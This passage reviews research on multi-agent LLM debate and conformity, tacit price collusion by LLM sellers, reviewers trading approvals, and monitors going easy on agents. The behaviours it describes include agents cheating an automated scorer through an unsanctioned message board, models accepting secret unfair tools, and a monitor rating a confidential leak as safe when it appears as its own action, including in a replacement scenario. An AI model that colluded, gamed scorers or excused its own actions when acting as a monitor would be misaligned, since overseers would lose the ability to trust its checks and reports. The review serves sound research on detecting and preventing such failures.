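When the agents saw their peers' stances, they changed 2,436 of the 5,200 answers, or 46.85%. Of these changes, 960 were strict conformity, which is 39% of the changes and 18% of all answers. Another 1,342 answers also changed when the agent was alone, so without that control they could be mistaken for peer influence. The remaining 134 moved to an answer that no peer had given. The strict-conformity rate is higher, at 29.3%, because it counts only the 3,277 answers that were stable alone.

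Subtracting one flip rate from the other errs in the opposite direction. The difference is just under 10 points (46.85 − 36.98) because 581 answers that changed when the agent was alone did not change when it saw stances. These offset more than half of the answers that were stable when the agent was alone but changed when it saw stances.

The figure of 960 is uncertain, partly because the control was a single rerun. An agent whose answers vary could have repeated its answer once by chance, then changed it in the next condition for reasons unrelated to its peers. The control's wording also affects the result. On a second question set, GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

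Strict conformity corrected more answers than it spoiled, even though about half of the 1,811 answers that were wrong but stable came from agents with no peer who had the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that started with a wrong answer and had a peer with the right one against agents that started with the right answer, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's original answer. After seeing stances, the first group switched to the right answer in 33% of cases, while the second switched to a wrong answer in about 24%. GPT-4o therefore had some ability to tell good answers from bad, but the number of peers supporting an answer also influenced it strongly. In a constructed test where the agent began with a wrong answer, its final accuracy was 14% when one of its four peers was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were.

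Seeing peers' reasoning changed the answers of some agents that stances alone had not swayed, but it did not reliably lead them to the correct answer. Of the 487 pairs that changed only on seeing reasoning, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. To test what makes a peer's message persuasive, Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed susceptible and gave the agent a single peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it saw only the stance, 78% when the stance came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87% when the peer offered a plausible but faulty argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding the generic text lowered the adoption rate from 20% to 12%. All the models tested, including Qwen3-Plus, adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave the faulty argument.

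Debate improved the group's majority vote no more than having each agent reconsider alone. Across all 4,900 questions in the sample, including those on which the agents had agreed from the start, a majority vote on the first answers was right 76.22% of the time. This rose to 77.35% both after one round of full debate and after solitary reconsideration. Compared with solitary reconsideration, debate corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

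Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent harmful conformity. They trained a statistical model to predict, from the first round, which agents were likely to adopt a peer's answer, and gave the riskiest fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Neither the prediction nor the prompt used the right answer. Among those agents, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points and switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points when they gave a similar prompt only to high-risk agents that they knew to be right, but an operator who already knew which agents were right would not need a debate.

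Among answers that were stable when the model worked alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash conformed in about 22% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in about 39%, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when alone but only 48% when it saw peers' stances, which seemed to make it more consistent.

### Peer content or a longer prompt

Debate also adds text to the prompt, and *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separates the effect of the extra text itself from that of the peers' arguments. The study ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, using three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one control, each agent got the same instructions to revise but saw only its own earlier answer. In another, it saw reasoning that agents had written about unrelated problems. All the teams voted at the end. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems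 with awkward numbers, and from difficult subjects in MMLU.

| Accuracy (%) | One agent, one answer | Team, no peers shown | Team, unrelated text | Team, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
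| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy compared with a single agent. Teams whose agents revised their answers without seeing their peers' did slightly better still, so the gain came from revising and voting. Debate did not beat these teams in any row, though for Llama the differences were too small to be reliable.

On GSM-Hard, adding the unrelated text to the prompt lowered Ministral's score by 17 points, and replacing that text with relevant peer answers lowered it by a further 10.6. Most of the drop therefore came from having extra text in the prompt, whatever its content. Agreement among the Ministral agents also fell, from 55% without peers to 42% in debate, whereas conformity should have raised it. An agent that abandons a correct answer after reading its peers' answers may be confused rather than deferring to them.

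Llama's results on GSM-Hard are more consistent with conformity. Its agreement rose from 46.5% without peers to 67.6% in debate, with no gain in accuracy. The unrelated text is an imperfect control because it was coherent reasoning and may have contained useful examples of arithmetic.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that agents adopted the majority's previous answer at rates of up to 85.5%, which they call modal sycophancy. This measure may overstate how often agents give way. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had a rate of 95.4%, but its agents agreed with each other 96.5% of the time and abandoned no right answers, so many of them probably held the majority view already. A limit on reply length also exaggerated the gap between debate and solitary revision. When Ministral's replies on MMLU were limited to 350 tokens, 82% of them in the last round of debate broke off before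 giving an answer. With a higher limit, the gap shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3.

### Public agreement and private answers

An agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded, or it may only be going along with the group. Researchers who study conformity in people try to tell the two apart by asking again in private. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) did the same with GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave agents national identities, asked each one privately about an international issue, had them discuss it in groups of five, and interviewed them privately afterwards.

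In debates that began with one dissenter against four, 47% of the dissenters gave their original answer in the final interview. On average, those agents had expressed a different opinion 43% of the time during the discussion. Baltaji and colleagues treat such reversals as conformity under peer pressure. But a language model has no private memory to keep an opinion in, so it may have generated its usual answer again when the situation changed. The interviews were also unstable in other ways, with 15.6% of the final opinions after debates matching neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion.

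Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the models. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, but nobody writes "Spain" in the conversation. The agent answered once, saw three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, and then answered again. The share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

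Ni and Zou used a decoding tool to translate the model's internal activity as the agent began its second answer into a ranked list of words. They checked how often the intermediate step was in the top 100 and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control. Among agents that had given in, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma and only 0.03 for Llama. At least three of the models therefore still represented the intermediate step behind the answer they had abandoned.

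Ni and Zou describe their finding as a represented premise, not a belief, so it does not mean that the agents secretly disagreed. When they hid the agent's first answer, all four models still represented the premise after giving in, so a model can compute it from the question alone. The agents also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, which suggests that both lines of reasoning were active at once.

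Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of the questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden. Deutsch and Gerard's students also gave in less often when they had written down their first judgment. This suggests that an AI reviewer's early verdict should stay visible in the transcript, although this could also make a mistaken verdict harder to correct.

When an agent withholds its disagreement, other agents cannot respond to it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this effect mathematically. In the model, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below *c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*), where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing dissent and *a* is the rate at which they internalise an answer they have stated. If γ were 0.1 and *a* were 0.3, the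 critical rate would be 0.25. An agent that publicly goes along with the group can thus do harm both by depriving the others of an objection and by coming to hold the view it stated. As the model predicts, Mansuri and colleagues found that teams gained less from discussion when their agents withheld more dissent.

### Agents with a duty to oppose

An agent instructed to object might hold out longer than one that merely happens to disagree, but there is little evidence on this. Hao and colleagues, Wynn and colleagues, and Bertalanič and Fortuna did not assign any agent to oppose another. A proper test would put the same agents in the same disagreements, with and without an instruction to object, and include a control without peers for both conditions.

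The closest experiments vary the agents' instructions, and their results are mixed. Baltaji and colleagues ran discussions both as collaborations and as debates in which agents had to stand firm. In debates, the agent that spoke first abandoned its private opinion less often, but agents adopted another nationality more often, in 3.12% of messages compared with 0.26% in collaborations. Many of Ko and Geiping's debaters drifted from their assigned sides, but the design cannot show whether agents without an assigned side would have given way sooner.

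Newer models can sound much more or less agreeable without changing position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 political and social questions, using three versions of GPT-5.6 along with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, Qian instructed the agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies but 10–19% of hostile ones. Yet their final choice matched their first in 92–97% of comparisons.

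Agents told to be hostile therefore raised objections that seldom changed the other agent's choice, and agents told to be friendly voiced agreement but seldom changed their own. However, when a peer mildly disagreed and an agent replied that it strongly agreed with the peer, the agent switched its choice in 55–100% of cases. Qian's results are a useful check on the older studies, where agents often gave way, but the two are hard to compare because opinion questions have no right answer and models may have settled views on them.

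Some debate setups forbid agents to give way. The prompt in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reads, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance." An agent that holds its position under this rule is following instructions, so its firmness is not evidence of how it would behave as a reviewer free to approve.

Agents given roles such as skeptic or verifier can still change their answers. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, gave agents these roles on 100 MMLU-Pro questions and scored each debate on its process, including how far agents revised their answers for good reasons and whether one agent dominated. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases, and those with low scores in 40%. Reaching agreement was only weakly related to being right.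 Part of the difference in recovery comes from the scoring itself, because justified changes raise the score and a group cannot recover from a wrong majority unless some agents change their answers. The study also had no comparison group without roles, so it does not show whether a skeptic resists longer than an ordinary debater.

A duty to oppose could also do harm. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that forced dissent would lead agents to attack sound reasoning, though they call this speculative and did not test it. Hao and colleagues' intervention gives the idea some indirect support, because encouraging independence reduced corrections along with errors. In code review, an agent under strict orders to object might catch more faulty patches but also reject sound ones after the author has answered its objection.

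## How agents coordinate on purpose

A reviewer that never yields to an argument may still approve a faulty patch if it gains from doing so. Two agents can collude only if they do better together than by following their instructions. They also need a way to settle on the same conduct, with or without discussing it. Finally, each needs a reason not to defect, because an agent can often do better still by breaking the arrangement while its partner keeps to it. Economists have studied defection most closely, mainly in markets.

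### Why a cartel holds together

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts while its rival keeps the high price earns 12 that week. Each would undercut if they met only once, but if they meet every week, each can threaten to respond to any undercutting by permanently charging the competitive price, a strategy economists call grim trigger.

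Whether this threat works depends on how much a seller values future profit. The discount factor, δ, is the value of next week's profit relative to this week's, so at δ = 0.9 a profit of 10 next week is worth 9 today. A seller that keeps to the high price expects 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts expects 12 now and 6 in every later week, or 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good when 10 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. In general, grim trigger can sustain collusion if every seller satisfies

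δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

With these profits, the right-hand side is (12 − 10)/(12 − 6), or 1/3.

Keppo and colleagues, who build their pricing experiments on this condition, also show that sellers need more patience to sustain a higher price, because undercutting it brings in more money. They show that sellers also need more patience when cheating is hard to detect. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, the threshold in the example becomes 2/(2 + 4ρ), which is 1/3 when the rival always notices, 1/2 when it notices half the time, and 2/3 when it notices a quarter of the time.

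The condition shows when a cartel could last, but not how sellers that cannot talk would reach the same price. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process revised the sellers' instructions over three rounds. The revised instructions helped sellers coordinate by keeping a steady discount relative to each other, avoiding ties and recognising shared limits on the market. Sellers with these instructions priced more steadily than sellers that relied only on the market history in their prompts, and continued to do so in markets with different demand.

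### Reviewers that trade and monitors that cannot

The same arithmetic can describe two agents that review each other's patches, although this is an inference from the pricing model, not an experimental finding. Suppose a patch's author gains 4 points from an approval, and a reviewer loses 1 point by approving a faulty patch, because the operator might find out. If both agents are lenient, each nets 3 points. An agent that reviews strictly while its partner is lenient gets 4 until the partner retaliates, and if both are strict, each gets 0. The threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or 1/4, so even fairly impatient agents could sustain the trade. If the operator raised the reviewer's loss from a bad approval to 3 points, the threshold would rise to 3/4.

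This trade works only if the agents deal with each other repeatedly, because an agent that reviews one patch and then shuts down has no later approvals to lose. Each agent also needs a record of earlier reviews to tell whether its partner has kept to the arrangement.

A monitor is in a different position because the policy it judges never judges it in return. Leniency leaves the monitor worse off and brings no benefit in return, so it isn't worthwhile at any discount factor. Unless the policy can reward it in some other way, the monitor needs another motive to collude, such as a goal it shares with the policy. If the monitor wants the policy's action to succeed, approving is already its best choice, even if the two never interact again, so it has no temptation to defect and no punishment is needed.

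In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group cheat an automated scorer. These agents shared goals, and nobody had assigned them to oppose each other.

Agents that share a goal can coordinate without rewards or punishments, so their coordination does not fit Harrington's definition of collusion well. It can still count under the broader definition if each agent acts on what it expects from the other. If the monitor lets an action through and the policy neither knows about this nor expects it, the case is closer to the unasked favour.

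### Prices set by language models

Keppo and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about patience and information on sellers run by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. In each round, a seller received its own past prices, sales and profits and, in most conditions, its rivals' past prices. It did not receive the formula linking prices to sales. The researchers prompted each seller to maximise discounted profit, with a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (only the current round counts). They ran each condition ten times. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if that never happened.

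Some sellers faced a Q-learning program, an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Relative to $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | +22% |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | +10% |
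| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | +7% |
| Two patient, 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | +21% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | +2% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | +8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | +3% |

When only one seller could see its rival's prices, the result was roughly what the theory predicts. In a representative run, the seller without that access stayed at about $1.60. The other tried raising its price, got no response, and settled at $1.55. It could undercut safely because its rival could not see its price.

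In the pair with unequal patience, one seller had a discount factor of 0, meaning it cared only about the current round and had no reason to keep to a cartel. Collusion should therefore have collapsed entirely, yet prices remained 10% above the competitive level. Ordinary self-interest may explain part of this gap. When one seller charges a high price, the other's most profitable price for that round also rises.

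Using models of different sizes did not prevent coordination. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one experimented for a few hundred rounds before learning to follow. They took 458 rounds on average to converge, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model, but ended up at nearly the same price. A difference in ability may also fail to prevent coordination between a strong policy and a weak monitor, although sellers and monitors have different incentives.

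The 3% figure for five sellers is low partly because of the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues compare every average with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. Their demand formula gives about $1.31 for five sellers, so $1.51 is roughly 15% above the competitive level rather than 3%. On the same basis, average prices were about 23% above the competitive level with four sellers and about 46% above it with three. Collusion still weakened as the number of sellers rose from three to five, and the five never converged.

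How much these differences protect buyers also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced this to 36% and unequal data to 42%, both well above the 22% for two patient DeepSeek sellers. Two impatient GPT-5-mini sellers charged only $1.05, barely more than their cost of $1, although a seller maximising its immediate profit should have charged about $1.47. Patient sellers told to avoid collusion charged about the same, $1.04. Both prompts seem to have made the model charge as little as possible, so its prices don't reliably show how well threats of retaliation work.

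### Conduct and cognition

Keppo and colleagues defend their reliance on prices by comparing AI agents with executives. Nobody can verify whether executives who keep prices high have reasoned through a repeated game or just learned from experience that price cuts end badly. Enforcement against tacit collusion therefore targets "conduct, not cognition", and Keppo and colleagues argue that it should for AI agents too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly uses "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent.

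A seller's conduct includes how it would respond to being undercut as well as the prices it sets, and that response can be observed without knowing the seller's intentions. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high prices alone cannot show collusion, since sellers may also overcharge when they misread the market. The distinction affects the remedy, because removing the threat of retaliation would break up a cartel but would not help sellers that had misjudged demand.

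### Forcing a price cut

Sellers in a working cartel have no cheating to punish, so researchers can test for punishment by making one seller cut its price and watching how the others respond. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The sellers punished price cuts for a limited period and then gradually returned to cooperation. This is milder than grim trigger, in which punishment is permanent, but it can still deter cheating if the cheater loses more from the punishment than it gained from the price cut.

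*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) adds two checks based on the same theory. First, deviating should be profitable in the short term, since otherwise sellers would need no threat to keep them from doing it. Second, high prices should disappear when sellers are short-sighted, because sellers that ignore the future aren't deterred by threats about it.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran 42 markets of 300 rounds, each with two GPT-4 sellers that could not communicate and were not told to collude. One version of the prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but they rose further with the first.

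To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the markets to an early round and replaced one seller's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. That seller then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worrying about retaliation keeps prices up, but it does not show that the rival would have retaliated.

They also found that the sellers tended to follow each other's price changes, and that the effect faded over several rounds. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment but does not establish it, because a seller that maximizes only its current profit will also lower its price somewhat when its rival does. Tran and Yu found the same kind of correlation in a model they had instructed to consider only the current round.

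Tran and Yu therefore forced a price cut to test for punishment. They copied a running market, including each seller's history and the random numbers that would influence its later answers. In the copy, they made one seller cut its price by 10% for a single round, then compared the rival's next price in the two versions. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the forced cut takes one to $1.63. If the rival then charges $1.63 in the copy but stays at $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. A seller that maximizes only current profit would respond by roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so punishment has to exceed that. The cut should also lose money for the seller that made it. Q-learning sellers passed this test with a response of 1.3.

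Of nine pricing agents that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished, with a response of 1.01. But it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Several other models charged high prices without punishing anyone. In one set of tests, Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a strategic seller. Relative prices shifted for six of the seven agents tested, which seem to have been influenced by the size of the numbers in the prompt. The agents' written reasoning was also misleading, since open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

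Another experiment shows that two arrangements can look identical from outside. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, separately against two scripted rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, so undercutting did not pay, and the model learned to keep its price high. The other rival repeatedly undercut, and the model learned to match its cuts. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

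In both pairs, the sellers charged about twice their cost and earned roughly one and a half times the competitive profit. When the researchers forced a 10% price cut, the sellers trained against the copying rival ignored it, and the cut was profitable. In the other pair, the rival matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. Under Harrington's definition, only the pair that matched cuts was colluding. The other sellers had learned to behave as though a price cut would be punished, but neither would have punished the other. The enforcement was also weak, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs and still left cuts of up to 5% profitable in the main pair.

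Two agents that approve all of each other's patches may be trading approvals, or each may have learned in training that rejections lead to trouble, even though it would not retaliate itself. To test this, an operator could copy the project, force one agent to reject the other's patch in the copy, and compare how the other agent reviews the first agent's next patch in the copy and in the original. A harsher review in the copy would suggest a trade, unless the rejection had revealed a real fault that also affected the next patch.

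Tran and Yu point out that the forced cut would miss a seller that punishes only large or repeated cuts, and that their method needs a market they can copy. It would also miss collusion based on shared goals. A monitor whose goal is for the policy to succeed has no reason to punish it, so a lack of retaliation would not rule out collusion.

### Plans that agents do not carry out

*Colosseum* studies collusion within teams that are supposed to cooperate, such as agents dividing up software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. Some of the agents form a coalition with its own objective, which is closer to sharing a goal than to exchanging favours. The researchers know how each task is scored, so they can compare the team's result with the best possible one. The shortfall, called regret, is 12 if the best division of tasks would score 100 and the team scores 88.

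Incompetent agents also produce regret, so *Colosseum* compares each result with runs in which the coalition has no private channel. To measure who bears the loss, it also calculates how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If this shortfall averages 5 points for agents outside the coalition and 2 for members, the coalition's advantage is 3.

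In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Another model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the rating rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), but the coalition's advantage did not reliably increase (+0.31, interval −0.52 to 1.19). Eleven of the 19 models showed some increase in advantage, about as many as chance would produce.

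The increase in the rating is small, and some of the messages behind it may have been harmless. In one example from the unprompted runs, an agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. A private channel also gives agents more room to communicate, so its effect may not be due to secrecy. In a longer test of GPT-4.1-mini, the coalition did gain an advantage, but the researchers had picked that model because its earlier result was high, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

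When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the coalition's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least a full point in 15. Yet agents often colluded only in their messages, choosing actions that did not serve their plans. To check whether two colluding Kimi-K2 agents had failed because others had already taken the best tasks, the researchers let the pair choose first. The two agents still passed over better options and gained little.

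A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag plans that have no effect. It could also miss agents that gain at others' expense without discussing it. *Colosseum* is useful because it examines both messages and actions. However, it can measure regret only because it has the correct objective and the score for every possible choice, and few code reviews provide either.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

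Agents told to collude are following instructions, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they could refuse. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let 12 models choose whether to collude in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and state what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players compete for apples but must also keep a shared river clean so that the apples grow.

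Liar's Bar resembles code review in that each player is the only check on the one before. Two players who let each other's bluffs pass are acting much like two reviewers who trade approvals.

Zeng and Rudzicz offered each agent a tool, either a private channel to one other player or a private strategic hint. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and that the agent could decline. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

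Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Their refusals also protected other players, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 often chose Claude as their partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint, but only 3% of its offers led to a working alliance.

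The same ten models also accepted tools that were available to all players on equal terms at least 95% of the time, so their high acceptance rates for unfair tools do not by themselves show that they wanted to exploit anyone. Some of them may accept any tool they are offered. Only Qwen2.5-72B clearly distinguished between fair and unfair offers, refusing the unfair tools and accepting all the fair ones. Claude, the other model that refused the unfair tools, refused the fair ones as well.

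When the prompt did not tell agents to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%. This is stronger evidence of a motive, since it suggests that both had been accepting the hint largely for the gain. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and none of the eight open-weight models tested this way changed its rate.

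Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small open-weight models play the games with the tools. Alliance members coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in score. In Liar's Bar, though, the hint included advice not to challenge their partner, so agents that used the hint were partly following that advice and had not worked out the arrangement themselves.

Refusals depended heavily on how the offer was worded. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. An agent that accepts a neutral offer may not have realised that the tool would harm anyone, so these rates do not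 measure willingness to cheat. But outside experiments, tools that enable collusion will rarely be labelled unfair, so the neutral wording is probably the better guide to what agents would accept in practice.

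## Why evaluators go easy on the agents they evaluate

A lenient monitor is harder to explain than two reviewers that trade approvals, because the policy it watches usually has nothing to give it in return. It is also harder to detect, because a monitor that approves everything leaves much the same record as a good monitor watching a policy that never does anything wrong.

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's email forwards a confidential contract to an outside address, and the monitor rates the risk at 1 out of 10. The monitor may be the same model as the agent and have judged the action as if it had taken it itself. It may have recognised the leak but given a low rating because a high one would get the agent shut down. It may never have opened the attachment because it assumed security was another agent's job. Or the two may have agreed that the monitor would let such actions through.

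| Cause of the low rating | Did the monitor recognise the leak? | Did the policy take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the action as its own | Not fully | No |
| Protecting a peer | Yes | No |
| Leaving the check to others | Often not | No |
| Agreed coordination | Yes | Yes |

Only agreed coordination is clearly collusion. The other causes of leniency do not fit entrainment well either, because the monitor is not copying the policy or deferring to it.

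Monitors can also be lenient toward agents in general. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI models that judge computer-operating agents, and found that the judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures when the agent ended by claiming success. To establish any other cause, an experimenter has to show leniency beyond this general tendency, usually by keeping the action the same and changing one circumstance.

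### Judging one's own work

Developers often have a model check its own work. For example, they may have a coding agent write a patch, then ask it in the next message whether the patch is safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this arrangement affects how the model rates the work. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

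The researchers compared three formats. In the baseline, the model saw the patch in a new conversation, inside the user's message. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The researchers compared ratings of the same patch, so a difference between formats could not come from the patch's style or quality. They also varied who had really written the patch, which was possible because software can insert another model's patch into a conversation as though the rater had produced it.

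The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some models wrote and rated patches for real software problems. A second set of coding tasks used a form of prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material that a model reads), in which the researchers planted comments that asked for insecure code and were disguised as notes from the project's maintainer. The experiments also included 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and malware pop-ups, and a simulation in which an email assistant facing replacement could leak confidential documents. Every model showed the bias on at least one dataset, but not on every dataset.

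The results on code correctness are the most reliable, because running a project's tests shows whether a patch works. In the baseline, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99 times in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, so wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 1 in 100 to about 8 and 11 in 100, respectively. This happened mostly because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

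When the monitor rated patches by another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. The bias therefore seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the conversation presents the patch as its own. A developer could easily miss this problem by testing a monitor on other models' stored patches, where its AUROC is 0.99, and then deploying it to rate its own work, where its AUROC is 0.89.

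For the prompt-injection tasks, Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction. In one setting, self-attribution made the monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch. A fivefold increase could be a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so it does not show how many insecure patches the monitor approved. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a genuine leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Extreme shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

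Telling the model outright that it had written the patch had little effect. In fresh conversations, the researchers told some monitors that the patch was their own, told others that another model had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings across these conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Letting the monitors reason longer before rating did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to the way people defend decisions they have already made, but they do not know the mechanism.

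Not all models show the bias. In a test on essays the models had not written, three of the ten became more lenient on average when the format implied that they had written the essay, and seven became stricter. The tasks were also short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

### Labels and self-preference

Another experiment found that stated authorship does affect scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients, such as characters and events, which they or other models had picked from a shared list. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had picked it. With research proposals, the same change of label raised the overall score by about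 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The effect on story ingredients is about 7% of the scale, and the effect on proposals is about 2%. Half a point on Khullar and colleagues' scale is 5%, so their data could also contain an effect as small as the one on proposals. Labels may also matter more for creative work, where no test can show that a rating is wrong.

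Self-attribution bias is different from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing over other models'. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in stronger models was justified because their answers were better, and that longer reasoning reduced the harmful part. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four well-known studies and attributed about 90% of the measured effect to uncertainty, since a judge that cannot tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, self-preference disappeared from unlabelled ratings after they adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness.

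Medical judging is an exception. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8%. An operator who uses the same model as both policy and monitor therefore cannot rely on hiding the model's name to make the monitor neutral.

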